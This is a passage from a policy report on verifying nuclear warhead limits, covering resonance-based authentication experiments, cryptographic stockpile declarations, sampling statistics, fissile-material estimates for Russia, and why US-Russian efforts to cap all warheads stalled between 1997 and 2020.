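| Gamma-ray resonance (2017) | Depleted uranium between plastic blocks, with lead replacing uranium in the fakes | About an hour per object | 1.7 standard deviations from the reference | 4.6 with half the uranium replaced, 7.9 to 10.7 with all of it replaced |
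| Neutron resonance (2019) | A cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten | About 5 minutes per measurement | Passed at three angles, p = 0.58 to 0.98 | Wrong mixtures rejected at once, wrong shape rejected only after turning |
| Neutron resonance with analog electronics (2026) | A thin plate of highly enriched uranium, with depleted uranium as the fake | Runs on two days | Two runs agreed closely | 6 standard deviations |

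Philippe and colleagues used detectors without electronics, so there was no circuit to tamper with. Each was a glass tube full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons strike them. Seven tubes stood behind the cubes. The borderline fake differed from the reference only by one aluminum cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would give a result as far off as this fake's about once in 77 tries, so an inspector would need to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

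The researchers tested the cubes at only one angle and one neutron energy. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a more basic weakness. Fast neutrons pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way, so the original method could miss a fake made of well-chosen substitute materials. The method's developers have proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies.

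Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an effect that depends on the isotope. An atomic nucleus absorbs gamma rays at certain exact energies, called resonances, and then emits them again. When a beam containing many energies passes through a warhead, it loses some of its gamma rays at the resonances of the isotopes inside. The rest of the beam strikes a foil made of the same materials, and detectors count the gamma rays that the foil emits. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays the foil emits at that isotope's resonances.

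Only the host knows how thick the foil is, so inspectors cannot work out how much material is in the warhead. They can still compare two objects, because the same foil stays in place for both. This protects the design less well than preloading, because the inspectors see the readings themselves and might be able to solve for the unknowns if they had enough of them. To guard against this, the host can put extra plates of warhead material in the beam, so that any calculation gives only an upper limit on the amount in the warhead.

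Real warheads would take longer to measure than these stand-ins, which were much thinner. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a special facility with a stronger beam and 30 detectors would cost about $5 million. It would need 15 to 20 minutes per view for a uranium warhead like the physicists' model, and about five hours per view for the most difficult plutonium one. At three views per warhead, a facility running nonstop could check fewer than 600 of the difficult kind in a year. That is slow but workable, especially if inspectors check only a sample.

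Engel and Danagoulian used slow neutrons instead. Each isotope also absorbs these most strongly at certain energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival time reveals their energy. A shortage of neutrons at a given time indicates a specific isotope. The host adds a filter of secret composition, so inspectors learn only the combined amount of material in the object and the filter. In the researchers' simulations, a filter with 1.8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium left inspectors unable to tell whether a pit contained no plutonium or more than enough for a chain reaction.

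In the experiment, the fake with the wrong shape was a box that looked the same as the cylinder from the front. It passed when tested from that side (p = 0.42) but failed when the researchers turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees. Turning would not distinguish hollow spheres of equal thickness but different size if each turned around its own center, so inspectors would also have to shift the objects sideways. A host who does not know in advance which positions the inspectors will choose would find it hard to build a fake that passes in all of them.

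The high explosive in a warhead might weaken the neutron method's slow-neutron beam about a thousandfold, so Engel and Danagoulian designed their test for bare pits. The host would have to take the warhead apart under supervision before the measurement, and inspectors would need to be sure that nobody swapped the pit along the way. Gamma-ray beams do not require this disassembly.

Each of these experiments tested only one or two genuine objects, too few to show how often a genuine warhead would fail the test. This matters for a treaty because a false alarm could look like an accusation of cheating. Vavrek and colleagues attribute most of the 1.7-standard-deviation difference between their two identical objects to day-to-day changes in the beam. An inspector who rejected any object that differed by more than three standard deviations would have passed the genuine one, but not by a wide margin.

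### Smaller equipment and the latest results

The slow-neutron experiment of 2019 needed a large accelerator. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, replaced it with a commercial neutron generator and shortened the distance to the detector from 15 meters to 2. They tested the system on enriched uranium, depleted uranium and reactor-grade plutonium. The isotopes' signatures were visible within two hours, and analysis of the data came within 5 percent of the true uranium enrichment and within 6 percent of the plutonium's composition. This accuracy makes the method useful to an inspector, but it is also why a host would not allow its use on a warhead without some way of hiding the details.

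Kowitt and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, built an information barrier for this kind of equipment. It consists of about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. The device has no software and no chips with hidden functions. Its circuit counts neutrons only in two short periods after each pulse from the generator. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one period, while neither of the tested types of uranium does in the other. A row of lights displays the count.

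The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. Given the uncertainties in both, this is the six-standard-deviation difference in the table. The comparison was easy because the materials were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The generator's output also varied by more than 15 percent in a single day, and the researchers based their result on the two days without that problem.

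They did not have plutonium to test and did not try a fake with the wrong shape. They also say that the detector, power supply, cables and circuit would all need checking, and that somebody could still tamper with a simple part before delivery. Even so, the device improves on the weakest point of earlier systems, because each side has to trust only a list of parts instead of a computer.

Researchers outside the United States and its allies have also worked on such methods. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that proposes a zero-knowledge procedure based on deep learning.

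In the MIT gamma-ray method, each detector gives a total for the whole object instead of a picture, which hides the object's shape. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, used a computer simulation to test whether an inspector could work out the shape by repeating the measurement many times. From 1,030 readings with 1 percent noise, they recovered the layers of simple round objects, including one with three shells like a simplified warhead.

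The simulation favored the inspector by assuming that the object was perfectly round, that its center was in a known place, and that there was no secret foil. Engel and Danagoulian cite earlier work suggesting that two or three random angles are enough to catch a fake with the wrong shape, so an honest inspection would need far fewer measurements than the simulation used. The host can also change the foil for every new angle, which gives the inspector another unknown each time. But the number of measurements affects how much secrecy the method provides, so negotiators would have to limit it in the agreement.

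## How to count a whole stockpile, including what may be hidden

Even if inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead, they still need a way to count all the warheads a country has. To limit a whole stockpile, each side would have to declare all its warheads, and the other would need to know that the declaration is accurate and complete. It is accurate if the declared warheads are in their listed locations, and complete if there are no others. Inspectors can test accuracy with good records and random checks. Completeness is much harder to test because undeclared warheads could be in places inspectors have no reason to visit.

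### Declaring warheads without giving everything away

The simplest declaration that the National Academies describe gives a state's total number of warheads and how many it has assembled and dismantled each year since its first test. A more detailed one breaks the total down by type and status, and then by site. The most detailed lists every warhead by serial number and location. Inspectors need at least the figures for each site to know what they should find there.

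Governments treat such lists as secret and would probably share them only after years of growing trust, but sharing them is partly how that trust would be built. Cryptography offers a way around this. The state writes a record for each warhead, adds a string of random characters and runs the result through a public algorithm that produces a short code, called a digest. It hands over only the digests. Nobody can work back from a digest to its record, and the random characters stop inspectors from guessing records and testing each guess. Later, the inspectors pick a digest and the state reveals the record and random characters behind it. The inspectors run both through the same algorithm, check that the result matches the digest, and go to see the warhead.

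The state cannot change a record after handing over its digest, so it has to decide at the outset whether to lie, without knowing which records inspectors will ask for. The National Academies gave SHA-1 as an example of a suitable algorithm, but cryptographers have since found ways to make two different messages with the same SHA-1 digest. A state could use this to prepare a true and a false version of one record, so a treaty would need a newer algorithm. Pomper and colleagues propose that the two sides cryptographically exchange historical stockpile data as the basis for verifying any warhead agreement, whether a freeze, a limit or a reduction. They also warn that the two sides might struggle to define a warhead, because technicians regularly replace its parts and configurations differ greatly.

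Inspectors could also attach a tag that is hard to copy or remove to each declared warhead's container. Any warhead without a valid tag would then be proof of a violation, wherever inspectors found it. Without tags, the state could claim that it had just moved the warhead and had not yet updated its list. Los Alamos National Laboratory built a prototype for monitoring a bunker between inspections. A blanket containing magnets and a radio tag covers each container, and a camera and a magnetic sensor raise an alarm if anything moves.

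Monitoring a site's exits is harder for warheads than it was for missiles at Votkinsk, where inspectors only had to check vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A warhead fits into a much smaller vehicle. Inspectors at the gate would need radiation detectors, and they would also need a neutron or gamma-ray source to scan any container big enough to hold a shielded warhead.

### How many checks are enough

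Inspectors do not have to see every warhead. Suppose that a fraction f of the entries in a declaration is false, for instance because the warhead is not where the list puts it. An entry chosen at random is then true with probability 1 − f, and n entries are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of 4,000 entries are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false entry. The formula slightly understates their chances because they would not check the same warhead twice. Allowing for that, they would need 288 checks for a 95 percent chance.

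| False entries among 4,000 | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 400 (10 percent) | 29 |
| 200 (5 percent) | 58 |
| 40 (1 percent) | 288 |
| 4 (0.1 percent) | About 2,100 |
| 1 | 3,800 |

If the share of false entries stays the same, a larger stockpile requires few additional checks. Finding a 1 percent violation would take about 300 checks among either 4,000 or 40,000 entries, although 1 percent of the larger list would be 400 warheads instead of 40.

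These figures apply only if inspectors choose individual warheads at random, but in practice they would have to open bunkers. If the 4,000 warheads were in 400 bunkers of ten, opening 30 bunkers would show inspectors 300 warheads. But the state could put all 40 false entries in four bunkers, and inspectors would then have only a 27 percent chance of opening one of them. They would have to open about 210 bunkers for a 95 percent chance. Inspectors might also fail to recognize some of the false entries they see. If they recognized nine out of ten, they would need about 330 random checks instead of 300.

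A clean result is worth less to a suspicious government than to a trusting one. According to the National Academies, if a government initially puts the chance of compliance at P, and the inspections had a chance D of catching any cheating, then a clean result should raise its estimate to

P / [1 − D(1 − P)]

With D at 95 percent, a government that was 90 percent confident beforehand becomes more than 99 percent confident, while one that was 10 percent confident reaches only 69 percent.

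### Why sampling cannot find an undeclared depot

If a state keeps 400 warheads in an undeclared warehouse, every entry on its list can still be true. In that case the fraction of false entries, f, is zero, and so is the chance of finding one, 1 − (1 − f)^n, for any sample size n. Inspectors could find all 4,000 declared warheads in place and learn nothing about the warehouse.

They would need a clue from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), which contains the National Academies' chapter on declarations, reviews the possible clues. Purpose-built bunkers are easy to recognize in satellite images, but a cheating state would choose an ordinary building. One the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads. A small staff could replace batteries and tritium (a radioactive gas that decays within years) there without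 attracting attention.

According to the study, the surest way to find the depot is a leak from someone who knows about it. The study suggests that treaties should require states to outlaw taking part in violations and to guarantee immunity to people who report them. A government could screen its staff but never be certain that all of them would stay loyal.

Making new fissile material in secret is harder than hiding old warheads. Satellites can detect a reactor that produces enough plutonium for about ten weapons a year, because it gives off as much heat as a small city. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for a similar number of weapons is much easier to disguise, because it needs only about 10,000 square meters of floor and as much power as a large commercial building. Even so, a secret program would employ at least several hundred people, any of whom could expose it.

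The National Research Council judged that a complete secret production program would very likely be discovered, noting that American intelligence had learned of every known foreign weapons program well before that country had a weapon. That record is encouraging, but it could not include a program that nobody discovered. It is also weak evidence that intelligence agencies would find warheads and material that a state made openly decades ago and then left off its list.

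### Counting the material instead

Analysts can also estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has ever produced, subtract what it has used or can show to inspectors, and treat the rest as possible warheads.

Podvig's *Russian Production of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2011) estimates the total output of the Soviet enrichment plants from their history. By 1988, when the Soviet Union stopped enriching uranium for weapons, the plants had produced about 400 million separative work units, which measure the effort of concentrating uranium-235. About 136 million went into fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors. The remaining 264 million would have been enough for 1,250 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium.

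| Russian highly enriched uranium, September 2010 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced | 1,250 |
| Diluted and sold to the United States as power-station fuel | −400 |
| Used in reactors that made plutonium and tritium | −45 |
| Diluted under a smaller American program | −12.6 |
| Used in research reactors | −12.3 |
| Lost in processing | −10 |
| Used in nuclear tests | −7 |
| Used in making fuel from recycled uranium | −1.8 |
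| Left (rounded) | 760 |

Podvig assumed that total enrichment work could be off by about 5 percent, which accounts for most of the 110-tonne uncertainty in the amount produced. A 5 percent error in how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste creates a further uncertainty of 40 tonnes. Combining the two as independent errors gives √(110² + 40²), or about 120 tonnes. Smaller items, such as the amount used in tests, hardly matter. That amount is partly a guess and could be wrong by half, but this would change the total by only 3 or 4 tonnes.

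Estimates for plutonium depend instead on how much power the reactors ran at over the years. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has declared how much plutonium it produced for weapons, and Diakov (2011) explains in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* that outside analysts have to make assumptions about the reactors' power. In 2009, the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces said in *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* that estimates of both materials were accurate to no better than 30 percent.

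Estimates have since become more precise. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues estimate that Russia has 88 ± 8 tonnes of plutonium and 672 ± 120 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them. A year later, the International Panel on Fissile Materials also put the plutonium at about 88 tonnes in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

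An 8-tonne error in the plutonium estimate is equivalent to 2,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each. That is almost half of Russia's stockpile, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates at about 4,400 warheads. The error in the uranium estimate is equivalent to 4,800 weapons at 25 kilograms each, the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure for a first bomb. The two numbers should not be added, because many warheads contain both materials.

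Russia's 88 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 22,000 warheads, five times its estimated stockpile. The total therefore gives no useful upper limit on the number of warheads Russia has, unless Russia also declares how much of the plutonium is outside warheads and lets inspectors measure it.

### How much could stay hidden

Russia could not count on hiding 8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 2,000 warheads, even though the estimate of its stockpile is uncertain by that much. Suppose inspectors became suspicious of any declaration more than 8 tonnes below their own estimate, and 8 tonnes is two standard deviations. If Russia hid 8 tonnes, it would have only an even chance of escaping suspicion, since the inspectors' estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If it hid 16 tonnes, its chance would be about 2 percent. If it hid 1.6 tonnes, enough for 400 warheads, its chance would be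 about 94 percent.

The National Research Council, the source of this method, reached a similar answer from its own estimates in 2005. It judged that Russia and the United States could each be confident of hiding material for several hundred weapons from this statistical check. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan for one or two.

The published margins of error may also be too narrow, because they do not always cover mistaken assumptions. Friess and colleagues put France's weapon uranium at 25 tonnes, plus or minus 6. They also cite a 2014 analysis that estimates only 6 to 10 tonnes, because the French enrichment plant may have been smaller and run for less time than analysts had thought.

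Even with access to its own records, the United States cannot account for 2.8 tonnes of the plutonium it produced or acquired, an amount equal to 2.5 percent of its production and enough for 700 warheads. The National Research Council attributes the gap to errors in measurement and record keeping. An honest Russian declaration would probably contain a similar gap, and inspectors could not tell from the gap alone whether it came from errors or a hidden reserve.

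The amount of plutonium in each warhead is secret too, and may differ by a factor of two or more between designs. Suppose a state declares 500 kilograms of plutonium in 100 warheads. Even if inspectors are certain about the 500 kilograms, the warheads might contain only 4 kilograms each, which would leave enough for 25 undeclared warheads. Inspectors would learn the true amount per warhead gradually, as the state dismantled warheads and handed over the plutonium.

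South Africa is the best test of these methods so far. In March 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a history of the program, a list of the people who had worked on it, and permission to inspect any relevant site. The agency's inspectors easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. To check that there was no more, they used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its production day by day. They concluded that the plant's waste contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts showed, and sample measurements confirmed this.

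Inspectors in South Africa were left with an uncertainty of less than 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the declared uranium and roughly enough for one bomb. South Africa had a small program with a short history, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Five percent of Russia's uranium would be about 34 tonnes, enough for more than 1,300 bombs.

Since then, outside checks on Russian material have weakened. IPFM counts 25 tonnes of Russian weapon plutonium as unavailable for weapons because Russia pledged, in an agreement with the United States, not to use it for them. Russia formally left that agreement in October 2025. Another 15 tonnes is subject to American monitoring under a 1997 agreement, but IPFM thinks inspections are unlikely at present. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on Russia's word that the two stocks, which together are enough for 10,000 warheads, are not being used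 in weapons.

### Reading old reactors

Retired reactors contain physical evidence of how much plutonium they made, and studying it is called nuclear archaeology. Thirteen graphite-core reactors produced essentially all of Russia's plutonium. Graphite contains traces of titanium, and while a reactor runs, some titanium atoms absorb neutrons and become heavier isotopes. The same supply of neutrons turns uranium into plutonium. The proportions of titanium isotopes in a graphite sample therefore show how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's lifetime, and analysts can use that to estimate the plutonium output without knowing how much titanium the graphite originally contained.

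According to the National Research Council, the error in estimating plutonium production could be as low as 2 percent. For the American graphite reactors at Hanford, which produced 76.4 tonnes, that would be 1.5 tonnes, or enough for about 380 warheads. This would be much more accurate than estimates based on assumptions about reactor power, but not accurate enough to rule out a hidden reserve of a few hundred warheads.

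The method also needs an accurate model of how neutrons moved through each reactor. The National Research Council knew of no comparable technique for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite, such as those that made another 36.1 tonnes of American plutonium. Graphite also can't show what happened to the plutonium after it was made, so analysts still need records of how much the country used in tests or lost in waste. Russia planned to seal its old reactors behind radiation barriers, which would make sampling much harder. As of early 2005, American and Russian experts had discussed a joint experiment, but nobody had funded it.

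Uranium is a worse problem because enrichment plants leave behind only depleted uranium. Analysts could in principle work out how much uranium-235 was removed from it. But the United States alone stores about 500,000 tonnes, left over from making both bomb material and power-station fuel, in some 60,000 steel cylinders. Measuring it all would be very expensive and probably still too inaccurate. Inspectors could instead check whether the age and contents of random cylinders match the plant's records, which would help to catch forged records but not give a total.

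### Checking that warheads are absent

A treaty could avoid the difficulty of counting warheads by requiring certain places to have none. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) proposes this for short-range weapons. Russia has 12 large national storage sites for nuclear weapons and about 35 smaller ones near the bases that would use them. Under the proposal, Russia would move its short-range warheads to the national sites, and the United States would move its bombs from vaults at European air bases to the United States or to central storage. Each side could then inspect the sites the other had emptied.

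Neither government would have to reveal how many warheads it has, what types they are or how they work. Inspectors would not need an information barrier, because an empty bunker holds no classified information. Naming the sites would also settle a dispute over the 1991 pledges, under which Russia counted depots next to naval piers as "central" storage. For example, Russia's warheads for the Kaliningrad region could not stay at the local depot, whose national-level counterpart is more than 1,000 kilometers away.

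Podvig's proposal does not require a search of the whole country either. It assumes that both governments keep their warheads in guarded, purpose-built depots whose locations the other side already knows. That is reasonable in peacetime, since a government gains little from keeping warheads in unsafe buildings near its bases. But Russian specialist troops can probably keep warheads outside a depot for days or even weeks, and either side could move warheads back to its bases in a crisis. The proposal would make such a move slower and easier to notice, but would not limit the total number of warheads.

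The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested the idea on 8 March 2023 at a former air-defense site near Menzingen, Switzerland. Its partners were the Swiss armed forces, a Swiss government laboratory, Princeton University and the Open Nuclear Network. A host team and an inspection team acted out an inspection of a depot that a state claimed to have emptied, using rules adapted from earlier treaties. UNIDIR also obtained satellite images of the site to support the inspectors.

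The inspectors set aside some containers for radiation measurements in separate bunkers. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes the neutron and gamma-ray equipment used to show that the contents were not nuclear weapons. Under an earlier New START rule, quoted in *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023), an object counted as non-nuclear if its average neutron reading was no higher than an agreed threshold. That test could miss a uranium warhead, which emits few neutrons, so the teams at Menzingen also used radiation sources to examine the containers.

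The exercise showed that the procedure is practical with a cooperative host, but it did not test inspectors against a host trying to hide a real warhead. Podvig and co-author Eleanor Krabill argue, however, that inspections rarely catch violations directly, and that the clearest sign of a violation has usually been a government's unwillingness to cooperate.

Podvig also suggests using central storage to dismantle weapons without counting them. Inspectors would secure the perimeter of a depot, and the state would declare how much fissile material was inside. The inspectors would then account for the material as it came out of dismantled warheads. They would not need to examine the warheads, but if the state had declared too little material, they would find out only when more came out than declared.

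A state could do some of this without a treaty. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* summarizes a UNIDIR report on "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets out a detailed protocol and proves its compliance to an international audience, possibly with independent observers. This works better for showing that a site holds no warheads than for showing how many warheads a state has, because a state can open an empty bunker to anyone but cannot show strangers its warheads.

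### When a hidden reserve would matter

If Russia hid 400 extra warheads, they would add 9 percent to its current stockpile of about 4,400. They would give Russia little, because the United States has submarines at sea and thousands of warheads of its own and could retaliate just as devastatingly. Russia would also need missiles or aircraft to deliver them, and satellites can count most long-range missiles and aircraft. Hidden short-range warheads would be easier to use because Russia's conventional army already has suitable launchers. They could matter in a regional war even if they did not change the balance between the two countries' long-range forces.

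The same 400 hidden warheads would matter much more at lower levels, adding 40 percent to a limit of 1,000 and tripling a force of 200. If all nuclear powers agreed to 200 each, the United States or Russia could secretly hold more warheads than any other country had declared, while Britain, France and China could hide only one or two dozen. Those three would therefore have more reason than the United States or Russia to insist on proof that declarations were complete before accepting deep cuts.

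The National Academies also conclude that lower limits would require smaller stocks of fissile material and more confidence in monitoring them. Some of that confidence could come with time, because each year that records, inspections and intelligence agree makes a false declaration harder to sustain, and dismantling warheads shows how much material they contained. This is a reason to start exchanging declarations while arsenals are still large enough that a few hundred hidden warheads would make little difference. The National Research Council expected that, even with full cooperation, a significant hidden reserve in Russia would remain possible for many years, and perhaps several decades.

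## Attempts to cap every warhead, and whether verification was the real obstacle

Between 1997 and 2020 the United States and Russia had four chances to extend their limits beyond deployed long-range warheads. In 1997 they agreed to negotiate about warheads in storage, and in October 2020 they came close to freezing the total number of warheads on each side, but neither plan became a treaty. The warhead limits in the treaties they signed in 2002 and 2010 covered only deployed long-range weapons.

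### The Helsinki framework of 1997

At a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on an outline for START III, the intended successor to START II. The treaty would limit each side to 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2007, about 1,000 fewer than START II allowed, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also include measures to make each side's inventory of strategic warheads transparent and to destroy some of those warheads. No earlier strategic arms agreement had included such measures, according to a White House fact sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists.

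The main purpose was to make the cuts harder to reverse, since START I let each side store the warheads it removed. An American official said in testimony published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, that another reason was the administration's and Congress's concern about how little they knew of Russia's stockpile.

START III as outlined would still have capped only deployed strategic warheads, and its transparency and destruction provisions covered only strategic warheads. In their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reductions*, Clinton and Yeltsin left short-range weapons and nuclear cruise missiles at sea to experts, who would explore possible measures "as separate issues".

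Negotiations were supposed to begin once START II entered into force, but it never did. When the official testified, the administration was still developing options and had made no decisions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two countries discussed transparency for nuclear weapons twice in the 1990s, first in a separate forum and then as part of START III, and failed to agree both times. Russia seemed unwilling to share even basic information about its short-range weapons. Some Americans also resisted, because public discussion of the number and location of American weapons in Europe could increase pressure to withdraw them.

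The two countries would also have had to agree on what "warhead" meant. Hadley (1998) compared the English word with its Russian counterpart, *boyegolovka*, in treaty texts and in the Helsinki statement, and found that their definitions differed. Hadley concluded that if Washington wanted START III to reduce nuclear explosive devices themselves, its negotiators would need a more specific term than either. Earlier treaties could use a looser term because they counted only what missiles carried.

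### The treaties of 2002 and 2010

President George W. Bush's administration did not discuss short-range weapons with Russia when it negotiated the Moscow Treaty in 2002. The treaty also dropped both Helsinki ideas, transparency and destruction. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the treaty was not meant to deal with short-range weapons and that the two sides could discuss the weapons' safety and security less formally, but those discussions never took place. The United States quietly withdrew some of its short-range weapons from Europe during the Bush years and did not ask Russia to respond.

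Congress had become more interested by the time of New START. Some senators worried that Russia's short-range weapons threatened American allies, and others worried that the weapons might be stolen. The Senate's December 2010 resolution approving the treaty called for the United States to seek negotiations within a year to address the "disparity" between the two countries' short-range stockpiles and to reduce them "in a verifiable manner". The defense authorization act for 2013 repeated the request and mentioned Russia's stored weapons as well as its deployed ones.

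The Obama administration raised the subject with Russia within the year. Russia showed little interest and refused to start talks until the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO had already made that difficult. In early 2010 political leaders in Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway called for the weapons to be removed, while some newer members saw them as proof that the United States would defend them. NATO's foreign ministers agreed that April that no weapons would leave without the consent of all 28 members, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton linked any removal to cuts in Russian weapons.

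Accounts differ on how hard Washington tried. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in the Hudson Institute's *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026) that Russia never agreed to follow-on talks and the Obama administration "didn't press". But the Congressional Research Service describes several years of American and NATO work on possible limits and transparency measures, and the administration reportedly also studied a treaty covering all warheads. Yeaw's criticism seems too harsh, although none of this work led to negotiations.

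### The freeze that Russia offered in 2020

In 2019 President Trump reportedly told his staff to develop an arms control approach covering every type of nuclear weapon. Marshall Billingslea, his arms control envoy, pursued it with Russia the next year. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and Russia wanted to extend it for five years, as the treaty allowed. In October 2020 the United States instead proposed a one-year extension together with a one-year freeze on all American and Russian warheads, according to Arms Control Today (2020).

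On 13 October Billingslea announced a "gentleman's agreement" at the highest levels. Within hours Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the American proposal "unacceptable" (Defense News, 2020). A week later the Russian Foreign Ministry offered a one-year extension and a political commitment to freeze the number of warheads for that year. The offer applied only if the United States made no "additional demands", according to CNN's *Russia says it's willing to freeze nuclear arsenal to extend arms treaty* (2020). The State Department replied the same day that it was ready to meet immediately to finalize "a verifiable agreement", Isachenkov and Lee (2020) of the Associated Press reported.

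Washington wanted the cap to be verified. Billingslea told PBS that this would take a declaration of each side's stockpile and additional monitoring, and argued that verification "is not an add-on" to arms control. Russia objected above all to portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch the gates of a facility, as Americans once did at the Votkinsk missile plant. In November, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov complained that Washington wanted Russia to "recount" its warheads and check which category they belonged to. The United States had by then held its presidential election, and Lavrov said that Moscow would wait "until the dust settles".

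Twenty-two years after Hadley's warning, the two sides had still not agreed on what counted as a warhead. The Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden* lists stockpile declarations, data exchanges and verification as the other open questions. In early 2021, the Biden administration and Russia extended New START for five years without a freeze.

According to the Trump administration, the offer was the first time Russia had agreed to include short-range warheads in arms control talks. Billingslea thought the two countries were close enough to reach an agreement, but outside experts argued that there was too little time and that any agreement would last only a year.

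Russia was offering to freeze a stockpile whose size it had never published. Without a declared starting figure, no later count could have shown an increase, so the American request for a declaration was reasonable even for a short freeze. Letting the deal fail over monitoring is harder to justify, because neither side could have added much in a year to a stockpile of thousands. Monitoring would have mattered more if the freeze was going to become the basis for a longer limit.

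### Whether verification stopped them

Verification can prevent a limit if no technique can detect violations, or if a government refuses the inspections that a technique requires. Both problems are real for warheads. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden Russian reserve of several hundred, and the 1967 test with real and fake weapons showed how much they could learn about a warhead's design while checking that it was genuine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), an agreement covering all warheads would probably need intrusive verification.

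The breakdown in 2020 is the best evidence for the verification explanation, but it mainly supports the second version, that governments refuse inspections. Portal monitoring was an old technique, although it is harder to use for warheads than for missiles. A declaration and gate inspections would not have revealed any warheads Russia had already hidden elsewhere, but as far as the public record shows, Washington was ready to accept a freeze without solving that problem, and Moscow refused even those limited inspections.

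American insistence on verification also grew as trust declined. In 1991 President Bush withdrew short-range weapons without asking for inspections, and in 2002 his son signed the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions. By 2020 the INF Treaty had collapsed over the 9M729 missile. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a count of at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated since 2000. Yeaw has argued of the nuclear test ban that a treaty becomes "a fig leaf" if states can gain from undetected violations.

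The Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads without any verification, so a lack of verification cannot by itself explain why the two governments left out stored and short-range ones. A defender of the verification explanation could reply that START I was still in force, so each side was inspecting the other's missile bases and had a fair idea of what the missiles carried, whereas nobody had inspected the warhead depots. But Powell did not give this as the reason for leaving out short-range weapons.

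The timing of the technology also fits poorly with the idea that verification was the obstacle. American scientists showed Russian colleagues equipment for matching warheads to templates in 1997, the year of the Helsinki summit, and a second system in 2000. If the lack of equipment had been the obstacle, these advances should have brought an agreement closer. But START III was held up waiting for START II, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty left out warhead transparency. Nobody had tested the equipment against deliberate cheating, but it did suit the more modest Helsinki goal of confirming that declared strategic warheads were being destroyed.

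Verification could also matter through domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman argue that opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because monitoring is weak, and the Senate's conditions from 2010 support this argument. The Senate asked for verifiable reductions and stated in its resolution that further arms reduction agreements must go through the treaty process, which requires its consent. A president who negotiated an unverified cap would probably have struggled to get it approved. A political commitment such as the 2020 freeze may not need the Senate's consent, but it has no legal force.

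### What each side would have given up

Russia's explanations mostly concern the military balance. Its officials regard short-range nuclear weapons as essential to Russian strategy, and American analysts see them as compensation for weaker conventional forces. When the Russian parliament was considering New START, Lavrov said further talks would have to take account of American missile defenses, weapons in space, long-range conventional weapons and the imbalance in conventional forces. In talks that began in 2021, the Biden administration wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, and Russia again proposed discussing missile defense and space. The United States ended the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It has not wanted to limit missile defenses or conventional weapons, and better inspection equipment would not have changed that.

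Equal treatment would also have required Russia to give up many more weapons than the United States. Suppose Russia has 2,000 short-range weapons and the United States has 500, the Congressional Research Service's 2021 figure. If each side gave up half, Russia would give up 1,000 and the United States 250. With a ceiling of 500 each, Russia would give up 1,500 and the United States none.

In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy and said the United States might reconsider it if Russia cut its short-range arsenal, returned to compliance with its agreements and changed other behavior. The review cited the INF Treaty, which followed NATO's deployment of new missiles in Europe, as a precedent. The Congressional Research Service calls this an imperfect model. The INF Treaty traded similar weapons, while in 2018 the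 United States asked Russia for a long list of concessions in return for one missile. The administration also said it needed the missile to reassure allies in Asia, which made its offer to give the missile up less believable.

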